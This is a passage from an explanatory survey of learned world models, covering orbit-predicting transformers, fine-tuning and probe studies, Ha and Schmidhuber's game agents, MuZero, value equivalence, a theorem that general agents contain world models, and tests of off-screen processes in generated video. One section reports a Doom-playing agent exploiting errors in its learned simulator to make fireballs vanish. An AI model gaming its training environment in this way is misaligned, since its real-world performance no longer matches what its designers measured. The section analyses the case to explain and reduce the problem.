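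Their second change was to add small random errors to the past positions during training, while keeping the correct next position as the target. The model learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs like those it would produce itself. With a suitable amount of noise, models that used ordinary numbers made more accurate 50-step rollouts than the best token models at every training set size tested.

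### Two positions or a hundred

Even with these changes, the model didn't favour forces. The third change was to limit how many past positions it could use. For short time steps, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t) / |r(t)|³ × Δt².

Here r is the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass and Δt is the time step. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term adds the bend caused by gravity.

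Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1 and a time step of 0.2. If its last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it inwards by 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is back on the circle. A model that is given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to that pull, because it has no other way to predict how the path will bend.

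A model given 100 of a planet's positions can instead infer the ellipse the planet has been following and continue along it, as Kepler would have done.

Linear probes supported this account. When the probes predicted the force from the model's internal activations, R-squared was about 0.999 with a context of two positions and about 0.9 with a context of 100. For the sizes and orientation of the ellipse, it was about 0.9 with the short context and about 0.998 with the long one. Intermediate context lengths gave intermediate results.

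The ellipse model also made better long-range forecasts, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Selecting a model by its forecasts would therefore favor the one whose internal numbers represent the force less accurately. Liu and colleagues suggest that a force-based model would work better in situations unlike its training data, but they describe this as speculation.

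The context of two positions works partly because Liu and colleagues simplified the problem by giving every star the same mass, so gravity was always equally strong at a given distance. In the original data, stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the Sun. A model would need at least three positions there to determine how much the path had bent, and therefore how strongly the star pulled. The researchers also had to know in advance what kind of law they were looking for in order to choose a context of two.

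Their evidence for a force-based model comes from probes, which show that the force is easy to read from the model's internal numbers. This doesn't show that the model would rely on force when learning new tasks, which the inductive bias probe tests.

### Whether fine-tuning damages what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make a different objection in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a bad result afterwards may mean that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge the test was meant to detect.

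They repeated the orbit experiment and measured the force in two ways. In one, they left the trained transformer unchanged and fit a single linear probe to one of its later layers. In the other, they fine-tuned the whole model to output the force, as Vafa and colleagues had done. They evaluated both methods on 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
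|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the input positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 | 82% |

The comparison with the input positions shows that the probe's results did not come from the probe alone. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had changed the model's deeper layers most. Afterwards, these layers contained less information about a planet's speed and its distance from the star, but they still contained information about mass.

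The nonsensical formulas came from the larger test, in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 systems with stars of different masses. Some people blame the formulas on narrow training data in which every star had the mass of the Sun, but that can't be the explanation, because it describes the test on our own solar system.

The unchanged model did not contain an exact version of Newton's law either. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's output gave a formula with a 1/r² term and an extra term that depended on distance and the star's mass, but without the product of the two masses. A correlation of 0.91 also leaves about 17 per cent of the variation unexplained. These results are compatible with the rough map that Liu and colleagues found.

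Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernova explosions badly. As expected, the linear probe failed to recover the explosion's energy, with an average error of 140 per cent. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, which suggests that the networks had learned the answer during the test.

These results weaken the claim that the orbit transformer had learned nothing about force. They do less to show that it is a good starting point for new tasks. People commonly adapt a trained model by fine-tuning it, and if fine-tuning erases what the model learned about force, the model will still predict the wrong forces.

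### Physical structure in rollouts

A model can also represent a physical quantity correctly but make predictions that are inconsistent with it. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained three copies of DreamerV3, a design for learned world models, on low-resolution video of a frictionless pendulum, whose total energy stays constant. Without using any measurements of the real pendulum, Bao searched the latent state for a quantity that stayed constant within each video but differed between videos. This quantity had a correlation of about 0.97 with the true energy in all three copies.

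The correlation alone proves little, because the same search on six untrained networks gave correlations of 0.17 to 0.91. Even a random network can preserve enough of the image to reveal the energy. Models trained on pendulums that gradually lose energy to friction were a better control. The search found no constant quantity in those models, so it does not simply find one in every model.

The energy-like quantity stayed nearly constant while the model received real video frames, but it drifted in rollouts. When Bao corrected the latent state at each step to bring the quantity back towards its starting value, the error over 50 steps fell by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent. Similar corrections based on random quantities usually made the error larger, with a median increase of 54 per cent, but in one of the three copies, some random corrections worked better than the real one. The drift seems to be a cause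 of the errors, though a small one in this experiment.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, added physics during training instead. They returned to planetary orbits and kept the 7,000 bins per coordinate. They trained one version of their transformer to output the planet's angular momentum as well as its next position. Angular momentum depends on the planet's mass, distance from the star and sideways speed, and it stays constant along an orbit. Although the model did not use this extra output in its rollouts, its average squared position error over 128 steps fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU. The size of the improvement varied greatly between training runs. The angular momentum version also did better than a version trained to output a quantity that does not stay constant, but only in three runs out of five, so it is unclear how much of the benefit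 comes from conservation.

Another change gave the model information about the distances and relative motion between bodies. Its position error was 0.06 square AU, compared with 0.20 for a similar model without that information, but the angular momentum of its predicted orbits drifted more. A model can therefore predict positions more accurately while following the laws of physics less closely.

The same researchers studied pendulums seen through images in an experiment that separates what a model represents from how it predicts. Two models had identical predictions of image features. One repeatedly predicted new features and converted them into an angle. The other read the angle and speed from the first two images, then calculated the motion from learned equations of mechanics. Over 20 seconds, the typical error in the angle was about 50 degrees for the first model and 13 degrees for the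 second. The second model was more accurate because of its rule for calculating how the pendulum's state changes.

In a closer comparison, the researchers replaced the energy-based equations with a network that could learn any acceleration. Its error was about 14 degrees, compared with 12 for the energy-based version. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from calculating with an explicit angle and speed, and only a little from building in energy.

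None of these changes made the orbit transformer predict forces reliably. After fine-tuning on 25 forces per orbit, the best version's predicted forces had an average direction score of 0.54, where 1 means they all point the right way, compared with 0.34 for the plain version. These scores also come from only one training run per version.

### Tracking dominoes without seeing the prime number

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, argue that a model that tracked every position, velocity and force without error might still fall short of human understanding. They dispute the assumption that a system understands something if it represents the relevant objects, their states and the rules by which they change. They do not claim that AI systems can't understand the world.

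One example, from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, is an imagined computer built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall, so signals can run through the network repeatedly. To test whether a number is prime, someone places that many dominoes in an input row and tips the first. The network tries possible divisors one after another. If it finds a divisor, a signal runs down the "divisor" track; otherwise, a signal runs down the "prime" track.

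With 641 dominoes in the input row, the dominoes on the divisor track never fall. A model that tracks every domino can predict this perfectly. It can also be used to show that a particular domino stays up because its neighbours never hit it, and that the neighbours stay up for the same reason. A person who understands the machine would explain that the dominoes on the track stay up because 641 is prime.

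Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that primality could be added to the model's state. They object that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders can add whatever concept is missing whenever a world model seems to lack understanding. The added concept alone then accounts for the understanding.

That objection works against concepts added only to rescue the theory, but primality leads to predictions that can fail. A model that represents the input as a number and the tracks as "prime" and "divisor" would predict that adding one domino to the input sends the signal down the divisor track, because 642 is even, and that adding another sends it back to the prime track, because 643 is prime. It would do so without simulating any falling dominoes. Researchers could look for a variable for primality inside a trained network, change it, and check whether the network's predictions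 change to match, as they did with the board in Othello-GPT.

Like primality in a list of fallen dominoes, force does not appear in a list of planetary positions, yet Vafa and colleagues could test for it and got a negative result. A theory of world models can therefore include abstract concepts and still be testable, if researchers say in advance what a model with the concept should be able to do. Gupta and Pruthi can still reply that a model might use primality correctly without understanding why anyone would build a machine to test for it.

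## Game-playing agents that learn their own simulator

The orbit transformer made predictions for the orbits researchers gave it. A model's errors matter more when an agent uses the model to choose its actions. The agent searches for actions with high predicted rewards, and a predicted reward can be high because the action is good or because the model is wrong. Designers influence which errors a model makes by choosing what to train it to predict.

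### A compressor, a predictor and a controller

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes agents for two video games, a car racing game and a version of the shooting game Doom. Each agent had three parts. A compressor turned each image, 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, into a latent vector of 32 numbers for the racing game or 64 for Doom. A predictor, which carried a memory from one step to the next, took the latent vector and the agent's action and produced a probability distribution over the next latent vector, because the same situation can continue in different ways. For instance, a monster might fire or stay put. A controller chose each action using weighted sums of the numbers in the latent vector and the predictor's memory.

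The researchers recorded 10,000 rounds of random play in each game. They trained the compressor to reproduce the images, then trained the predictor on the compressed recordings. They used the score only to train the controller, by testing many versions and generating new ones from those that scored best. In the racing game, the controller had 867 adjustable numbers, compared with more than four million in the compressor.

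In the racing game, a car earns points by visiting tiles on a randomly generated track. The game's designers consider it solved when an agent averages 900 points, and the full agent averaged 906. A controller that received the latent vector but not the predictor's memory averaged 632, because it wobbled and missed sharp corners.

### Wall bricks kept and road tiles lost

The Doom compressor reproduced the brick patterns on the side walls in detail, although they have no effect on the game. The racing compressor, trained the same way, failed to reproduce the road tiles that the car has to visit.

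Both compressors learned mainly by reducing the squared pixel differences between each image and its reconstruction. Suppose, for illustration, that a brick pattern covers 1,000 pixels and the outline of a road tile covers 20. If leaving out either one changes each pixel's three colour values by 0.1, omitting the bricks adds 1,000 × 3 × 0.1² = 30 to the error, while omitting the tile outline adds only 20 × 3 × 0.1² = 0.6. A compressor with limited space would therefore keep the bricks. The Doom compressor also had twice as many numbers to represent each image, which may have helped it keep the pattern.

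The missing tiles evidently did little harm, since the agent still solved the racing game. The tiles lie along the road, so a car that stays on the road will probably visit them even if its latent vector doesn't encode them. If some tiles had subtracted points instead of adding them, two tracks with the same latent vector could have required different steering.

Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training the compressor together with a predictor of rewards, so that it learns to keep the parts of the image that matter for the task. They note that the compressor might then need retraining for a different task.

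### An agent that exploited errors in its learned game

In the Doom game, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a maximum of 2,100, or about a minute. The researchers trained the predictor to estimate both the next latent vector and whether the player would die in the next frame, which let them replace the game with the predictor. The controller chose an action, the predictor supplied the result, and the controller chose again. The controller practiced only in these long rollouts, and it played the real game only when the researchers tested it.

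In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the monsters in the learned simulator from firing at all in some rounds. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a certain way, which doesn't work in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the agent could exploit the predictor. First, the predictor only approximates the game and is most likely to be wrong in situations unlike its training data. It could not even keep track of the number of monsters. Second, the controller received the predictor's memory as an input, so it was like a player who can read the game engine's internal variables and look for ways to manipulate them.

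An agent can rely on a model's errors even without this access. Suppose 1,000 strategies would each survive for 200 steps in the real game, and a model estimates each survival time with an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 steps. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about 520 steps, but an agent that picks that strategy will still survive for only 200. This gap grows as the agent compares more strategies.

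To make the errors harder to exploit, the researchers raised the predictor's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random each predicted step is. The predictor nearly always produces the most likely continuation at a low temperature, but at a high one, fireballs may swerve and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. The table shows average scores, with the spread across rounds after the ± sign.

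| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent survived almost to the end of every round in the learned game but did no better than random play in the real one. The learned monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the next frame was always more likely to have no new fireball than to have one. The agent therefore got no practice at dodging fireballs.

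Choosing the temperature by scores in the learned game would have meant picking 0.10, which produced the worst agent. The researchers had to test the agents in the real game to find that 1.15 was the best setting. The agent trained at that setting beat the 820 average of the previous leader on the game's public scoreboard. More randomness probably helps because a trick that depends on an exact sequence of events stops working when the events vary. Too much randomness makes the learned game so hard that the agent learns less.

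Random play also provides poor training data for a survival game. A random player lasted about 210 steps on average, so the recordings contained few examples of play near 1,000 steps. For harder games, Ha and Schmidhuber propose a cycle in which the trained agent plays the real game, the researchers add the new recordings to the training data, and they then retrain both the model and the controller. They also suggest rewarding the agent for reaching situations that the model predicts badly. The agent would then collect data where the model is wrong, whereas in the learned Doom game it exploited the model's errors to score points.

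### MuZero's hidden state

A model does not have to reproduce images. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to predict only the immediate reward, the value of a situation (the total reward it is likely to lead to) and the policy (how likely each move is to be chosen).

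MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, needed the rules of the game to work out the position after each move it considered. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that both systems look ahead by searching through possible moves, but AlphaZero searches through true game positions and MuZero through hidden states that it has learned. MuZero uses three learned functions:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

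pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far into a first hidden state, s⁰. For each move aᵏ that the search considers, g produces a predicted reward rᵏ and the next hidden state sᵏ, and f computes a policy pᵏ and a value vᵏ from that state. The search applies g and f repeatedly along many lines of play, concentrating on the promising ones.

In training, the system takes a stretch of recorded play and uses the moves it made to predict the reward, policy and value over the next five steps. It compares each predicted reward with the reward it received, and each predicted policy with the moves its search preferred at that point. It compares each predicted value with the final result in a board game, or with the points scored over the next several steps plus an estimate of what follows in an Atari game. Training reduces the sum of the three errors. It does not compare the hidden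 state with the image or the true position, so the hidden state can take any form that helps with the three predictions.

Training an agent this way on the Doom game would strongly favor keeping information about fireballs, even those that cover only a few pixels, but not about the brick patterns, which do not affect how long the player survives.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength at Go and matched it at chess and shogi, without being given the rules to use in its search. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 per cent for the best earlier system, which had no learned simulator. MuZero beat that system in 42 of the games.

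Searching further with the learned model helped more in Go than in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with searches that took about a tenth of a second per move. When they gave it ten seconds per move in Go, it did as well as a search that used the exact rules, which suggests that the learned model remained reliable in searches much longer than those used in training. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulated lines of play. They suggest that the Atari model may have been less accurate. But MuZero also played Atari well with almost no search, so a better model may have had little left to improve.

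### When two states can share a representation

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide a theory of what such a model can leave out. It starts from a standard calculation called the Bellman update. Let v be a function that gives a value to each state, and let π be a policy, a rule for choosing actions. The update replaces the value of a state s with

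T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)],

where E stands for the average outcome, A is the action the policy chooses, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Repeating the update brings v closer to the true value of following the policy.

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that uses only those policies and functions would get the same results from either model, even if one predicts the wrong next state.

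A small example game has four states: a start, a red room, a blue room and an exit. From the start, left leads to the red room and right to the blue room. Any action in either room leads to the exit, where the game ends. Under one scoring rule, leaving either room earns one point. Under another, leaving the red room earns one point and leaving the blue room earns five. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

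| Scoring rule | Value of red room | Value of blue room | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rooms | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Blue room worth more | 1 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

Under the equal rule, a model can merge the two rooms into a single state called "room" and still predict every value correctly, whichever policy the agent follows. Under the other rule, the merged state forces the model to give both rooms the same value. If the agent has visited them equally often, the model will predict an average of 3 points for "room" and a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for both left and right. The agent then has no reason to go right, although going right is worth five times as much as going left.

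Suppose a designer trains an agent under the equal rule and later switches to the other one. Telling the agent that the blue room is now worth five points would not be enough, because its model never recorded which action leads there. The agent would have to learn that part of the game again. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up, describes these models' ability to disregard aspects of an environment unrelated to the task as an advantage, but this is only true while the task stays the same.

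Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of acceptable models shrinks as the designer adds policies and functions. When every policy and function is included, only a perfect model of the environment remains. In the four-room game, each of the eight combinations of state and action has four probabilities that add up to 1, so a model has 24 free numbers. If the model has to give correct updates for two policies that take different actions in every state, two independent functions leave at most 16 numbers free, three leave at most 8, and four leave none.

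They also prove that training a model with limited capacity to predict the next state as accurately as possible can produce a model that gives wrong values, even though another model of the same size would give the right ones. A model that uses its capacity on bricks and leaves out the road tiles would be an example if the tiles affected the best way to steer.

Designers can also combine the two kinds of training. DreamerV3, the design in Bao's pendulum experiment, trains its latent state both to reconstruct images and to predict rewards. Predicting rewards helps it keep small details that affect the score, and reconstructing images helps it keep details that might matter for another task, but the two objectives compete for the latent state's limited capacity.

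### Policies the agent did not follow

Value equivalence depends on the policies as well as the reward. Suppose an agent in the four-room game has always gone left, and its model predicts that both actions lead to the red room. The model correctly predicts the result of every move the agent has made. Under the second scoring rule, however, it predicts a value of 0.9 for going right, when the true value is 4.5. The agent will therefore keep going left and never collect the data that would correct the model.

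If the model instead predicted 10 points for going right, the agent would try it, receive 5 and have a reason to update the model. An agent that keeps learning from the real game therefore tends to discover its overestimates, while an underestimate can last indefinitely. The Doom agent could not discover overestimates this way during training, because it practised entirely inside its model.

MuZero reduces the problem by choosing each move at random from those its search rates highly, instead of always playing the top one. But *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that the search both selects the actions and generates the policy's training targets. So the training data are mostly moves that the search already rated highly, and the values describe how well MuZero itself would do from each position.

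To estimate how a beginner would fare at Go, or to plan for a different scoring rule, MuZero's model would have to predict play that was rare in its training. A researcher can test these predictions by running the other policy in the real game and comparing its actual score with the predicted one. MuZero's playing strength can't replace this test, because a model can be accurate for the sequences of moves a strong player chooses and inaccurate elsewhere.

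### What competence at many goals requires

The four-room agent could succeed with a poor model because it had only one goal. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour must contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of its environment, however its designers built or trained it.

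The theorem assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always observe its current state. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and it does not change over time. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, so nothing is irreversible. A kitchen where a plate can break for good does not meet this last condition.

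A goal is either a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state eventually or in the next step. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible chance is 80 per cent and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the agent is deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

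The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with an unknown probability P. The agent has to choose between two goals:

- press button A, then pull the lever 25 times, with the gate opening at most k times;
- press button B, then pull the lever 25 times, with the gate opening more than k times.

The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. A perfect agent presses B when k is small and switches to A once k is large enough. If P is 0.3, the agent presses B when k is 6, because the chance of more than six openings is about 66 per cent. It presses A when k is 7, because the chance of at most seven is about 51 per cent. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can estimate P as 7/25 = 0.28 without seeing the lever pulled. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state produces a model of the whole environment.

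An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, since near the switching point both goals have almost the same chance of success. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal of this type with 25 pulls has a depth of 51, because each pull adds two subgoals (getting to the lever and producing the required result) and the button adds one. For a perfect agent (δ = 0), the largest possible errors are as follows.

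| True probability P | Depth 51 (25 pulls) | Depth 501 (250 pulls) | Depth 5,001 (2,500 pulls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

A higher failure rate weakens the guarantee but does not remove it. At depth 51 and P = 0.5, the estimate is still within 0.14 even if the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate. For any failure rate below 1, the error approaches zero as the goals get deeper.

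Long goals require an accurate model because small errors add up. For example, one way of doing a task might carry a 1 per cent risk of failure at each step, while another is safe. Over a single step, an agent that ignores the risk succeeds 99 per cent of the time, which meets the standard if δ is 0.05. Over 50 steps, it succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time, so an agent that meets the standard must take the risk into account.

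### Rare events the guarantee can miss

In the bottom row of the table, the possible error at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the true probability of 0.01. An estimate of zero is therefore within the bound, and it is the estimate the method would produce. The chance that the gate never opens in 25 pulls is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 per cent, so a perfect agent already presses A when k is 0. It would do the same for any P below about 2.7 per cent, and the reconstructed model would assign all these events a probability of zero. The method needs at least 69 pulls, or a depth of 139, to distinguish a one-in-a-hundred event from one that never happens using the agent's choices.

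The agent may know more than these bets reveal, since other goals could depend more directly on the rare event. But Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or some failures need not learn every unlikely transition. This is a serious gap for one of the uses they propose, which is to extract a model from an agent and check whether a plan is safe, because many accidents are unlikely events that make little difference to an agent's average success.

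Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. The method still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals the agents could handle. This suggests that good average performance can be enough to recover a model, though the environment was tiny and designed to meet the other assumptions.

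### What it means for an agent to contain a model

The theorem shows that someone could calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. It does not show that the agent does this calculation or uses a model to plan. An enormous table listing the best first action for every goal would also contain a model in this sense. In the Othello experiments, by contrast, Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its internal representation of the board, by changing that representation and checking whether the network's moves changed too.

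Richens and colleagues present their result as an answer to Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model. They conclude that no one can train a general agent while avoiding the difficulty of learning how the world works. The result limits how far Brooks's approach could extend in environments that satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but it doesn't count against the robots he built, which moved around offices without having to achieve arbitrary sequences of goals.

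A second theorem in the same paper covers agents with only immediate goals, which they must reach with their next action. Even a perfect agent of this kind makes choices that place no useful limit on any transition probability. Suppose one button opens a gate 60 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time. The agent needs to know only that the first button is better, and it would make the same choice if the probabilities were 2 and 1 per cent. The random Connect-4 player was similar, because it could almost always make a legal next move without knowing anything about the board.

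### Hidden states and missing facts

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between buttons A and B would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the gate. With a failure rate below one half, the agent has to favour the better button whenever one is much better than the other. The bound on the error is looser than before, rising from 0.10 to about 0.18 for a perfect agent with 25 pulls and P = 0.5.

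The second extension covers agents that cannot fully observe the state. It holds even if every state looks the same, so that the agent can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals used in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the lever and pull it the required number of times, whether or not it notices. Only the first decision, between A and B, requires knowledge, and to make it well the agent must know how likely the gate is to open. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to be quick, because random wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

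These goals still refer to the true states, so someone with full knowledge of the environment has to judge whether the agent has succeeded, and the agent can reach a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the hidden facts. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, no goal about observations depends on how the states change, so a perfect agent could know nothing about those changes. Cifuentes leaves open which facts an agent would have to learn in less extreme cases.

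The theorem also doesn't require an agent to know which of two facts causes the other. Suppose a lamp lights up at the same moment a gate unlocks. An agent can achieve every goal in this environment by knowing that its actions change both together. If someone replaces the lamp's bulb with a broken one, the agent has no basis for predicting whether the gate will still unlock. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than achieving new goals in the same one. This is the distinction Pearl drew between what occurs together and what would happen after an intervention.

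Researchers also choose the list of states before they apply the theorem. The kitchen robot with no information about latches put the chance of opening any drawer at 45 per cent. If the list contains only "closed" and "open", and the robot faces a new drawer on every pull, that estimate counts as an accurate world model by the theorem's standard. If the robot keeps pulling the same drawer, the chance of success depends on earlier pulls as well as the listed state, and the theorem does not apply unless someone adds the latch to the list.

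## Generated video worlds and objects out of view

Some things stay hidden from the camera throughout a task, such as a latch inside a drawer, while others are out of view only for a while. If the camera turns away from a bath while the tap is running, the water keeps rising, so a model that keeps track of the world should show a fuller bath when the camera turns back. This is a hard test for models that generate video, because they learn from images, and no image shows the bath while the camera points elsewhere.

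### Frames made from earlier frames

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a text description into a scene that a user can move through. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, the model generates 24 images a second, each based on the description, the images so far and the user's actions. In symbols, it draws the next image from

p(oₜ₊₁ | c, oₜ₋ₖ, …, oₜ, aₜ₋ₖ, …, aₜ),

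where c is the description, o stands for images, a for actions, and k is how far back the model can look. The new image then joins the past ones and the process repeats. An interactive model has to work one image at a time because the user may turn left or right at any moment. Parker-Holder and Fruchter consider this harder than generating a whole video, since errors build up.

A conventional video game keeps a list of objects and their positions, and updates it whether or not the player is looking. Genie 3 has no explicit 3D scene of this kind. Its information about an off-screen object comes from earlier frames, and its visual memory covers about the last minute, or 1,440 frames.

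Suppose a running tap raises the water in the bath by one centimetre every ten seconds, and the water is 20 centimetres deep when the camera turns to the wall. Thirty seconds later, it should be 23 centimetres deep. The images of the wall contain nothing about the bath, so the model has to find the last image of the bath, work out how long ago it was, and calculate the rise. Copying the old water level is easier and looks just as convincing. Copying is also correct for the sink, the towels and everything else that stays the same. After 90 seconds, the model can no longer access any image of the bath. The images it can access would be the same whether the tap was running or closed, so it can only guess.

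Training does little to correct this. A model that learns by matching real images is not penalized for getting the water level wrong while the bath is out of view. It is penalized only if the camera returns to the bath, which may not happen in most clips.

Earlier models failed much sooner. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of the game Minecraft, generated each image from the one before. Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that whenever a player looked straight up or down, Oasis lost the player's location and created a new world. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that Genie 2, announced a month after Oasis, could accurately redraw parts of the world that had left the view. But redrawing a wall that has stayed the same is easier than showing how far a bath has filled while out of view.

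### Processes that stop behind a curtain

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tests whether processes in generated video continue while out of view. Its benchmark, STEVO-Bench, has 225 tasks involving processes such as water filling a glass, a pump inflating a tyre and dominoes falling. Each task gives a model a starting image and instructions to start a process, hide it partway through and then reveal it. Ordinary video generators receive a prompt that asks for a curtain or a piece of cardboard in front of the scene, or for the lights to go out. For models with a steerable camera, the researchers turn the camera away and back, for instance 30 steps right and 30 steps left.

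The researchers excluded videos in which the process never started or the object stayed visible. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that accepts video input, to check whether the process in each remaining video advanced while hidden, whether the events were physically plausible, and whether the scene was otherwise coherent. The table shows the percentage of videos that passed all three checks.

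| Model | Steerable camera | Process advanced | Physically plausible | Coherent | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | No | 17.4 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 8.7 |
| Sora 2 Pro | No | 13.1 | 85.5 | 69.7 | 8.1 |
| WAN 2.2 | No | 7.7 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 0.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | No | 4.1 | 42.1 | 59.1 | 0.9 |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | No | 1.4 | 68.5 | 67.1 | 0.5 |
| Genie 3 | Yes | 2.9 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 0.0 |
| HY-WorldPlay | Yes | 0.0 | 72.2 | 88.2 | 0.0 |
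| LingBot-World | Yes | 3.4 | 40.7 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| GEN3C | Yes | 0.0 | 30.6 | 82.4 | 0.0 |

A high coherence score can be misleading because a frozen scene is easy to keep coherent. HY-WorldPlay had the best coherence score, but none of the processes in its scenes advanced. The random Connect-4 player similarly got a perfect compression score by treating every board alike.

The better models can often generate the same processes in full view. When Ma and colleagues left out the hiding step for Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, the process advanced in 84.6 per cent of videos, and 46.2 per cent passed every check. With the hiding step, they report averages of 17.4 and 12.4 per cent. Their table gives averages of about 15 and 8 per cent for the two models instead, but the drop is large with either set of figures.

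Part of the drop may come from the longer prompts, since the model also has to generate the curtain correctly. Ma and colleagues removed videos in which the curtain failed to hide the object, but this only partly addresses the problem. In a better comparison, the curtain would come down beside the object, so that the prompt is just as complicated but the process stays visible.

Three people labelled 180 of the videos, which gives a check on Gemini's reliability as the judge. Gemini agreed with a given person about progress 79.5 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 74.7 per cent of the time. But most videos showed no progress, so a judge that always answered "no" would also agree often. On a measure that gives equal weight to videos with and without progress, where guessing scores 50 per cent, Gemini scored 64 per cent and people scored 62. Differences of a few points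 between models therefore mean little, but the judge's errors are much less likely to explain the difference between 85 and 17 per cent.

In generated videos, processes commonly stop and objects commonly change while they are out of view. In one Veo 3 video, an air mattress with an open valve stops deflating when the lights go out. In another, a rectangular sponge is round when it comes back into view. Models with a steerable camera tend to freeze the whole scene when the camera turns. When they do continue a process, the camera often stops responding to commands. In one example, a user keeps steering right while a rocket launches, but the view tilts up to follow the rocket.

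Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data causes the freezing. To get varied camera movements, developers use computer-rendered videos in which only the camera moves. A model could learn from these that scenes stay still when the camera turns, much as the pneumonia model learned to associate asthma with a low risk of death. The researchers did not retrain a model on different data to check.

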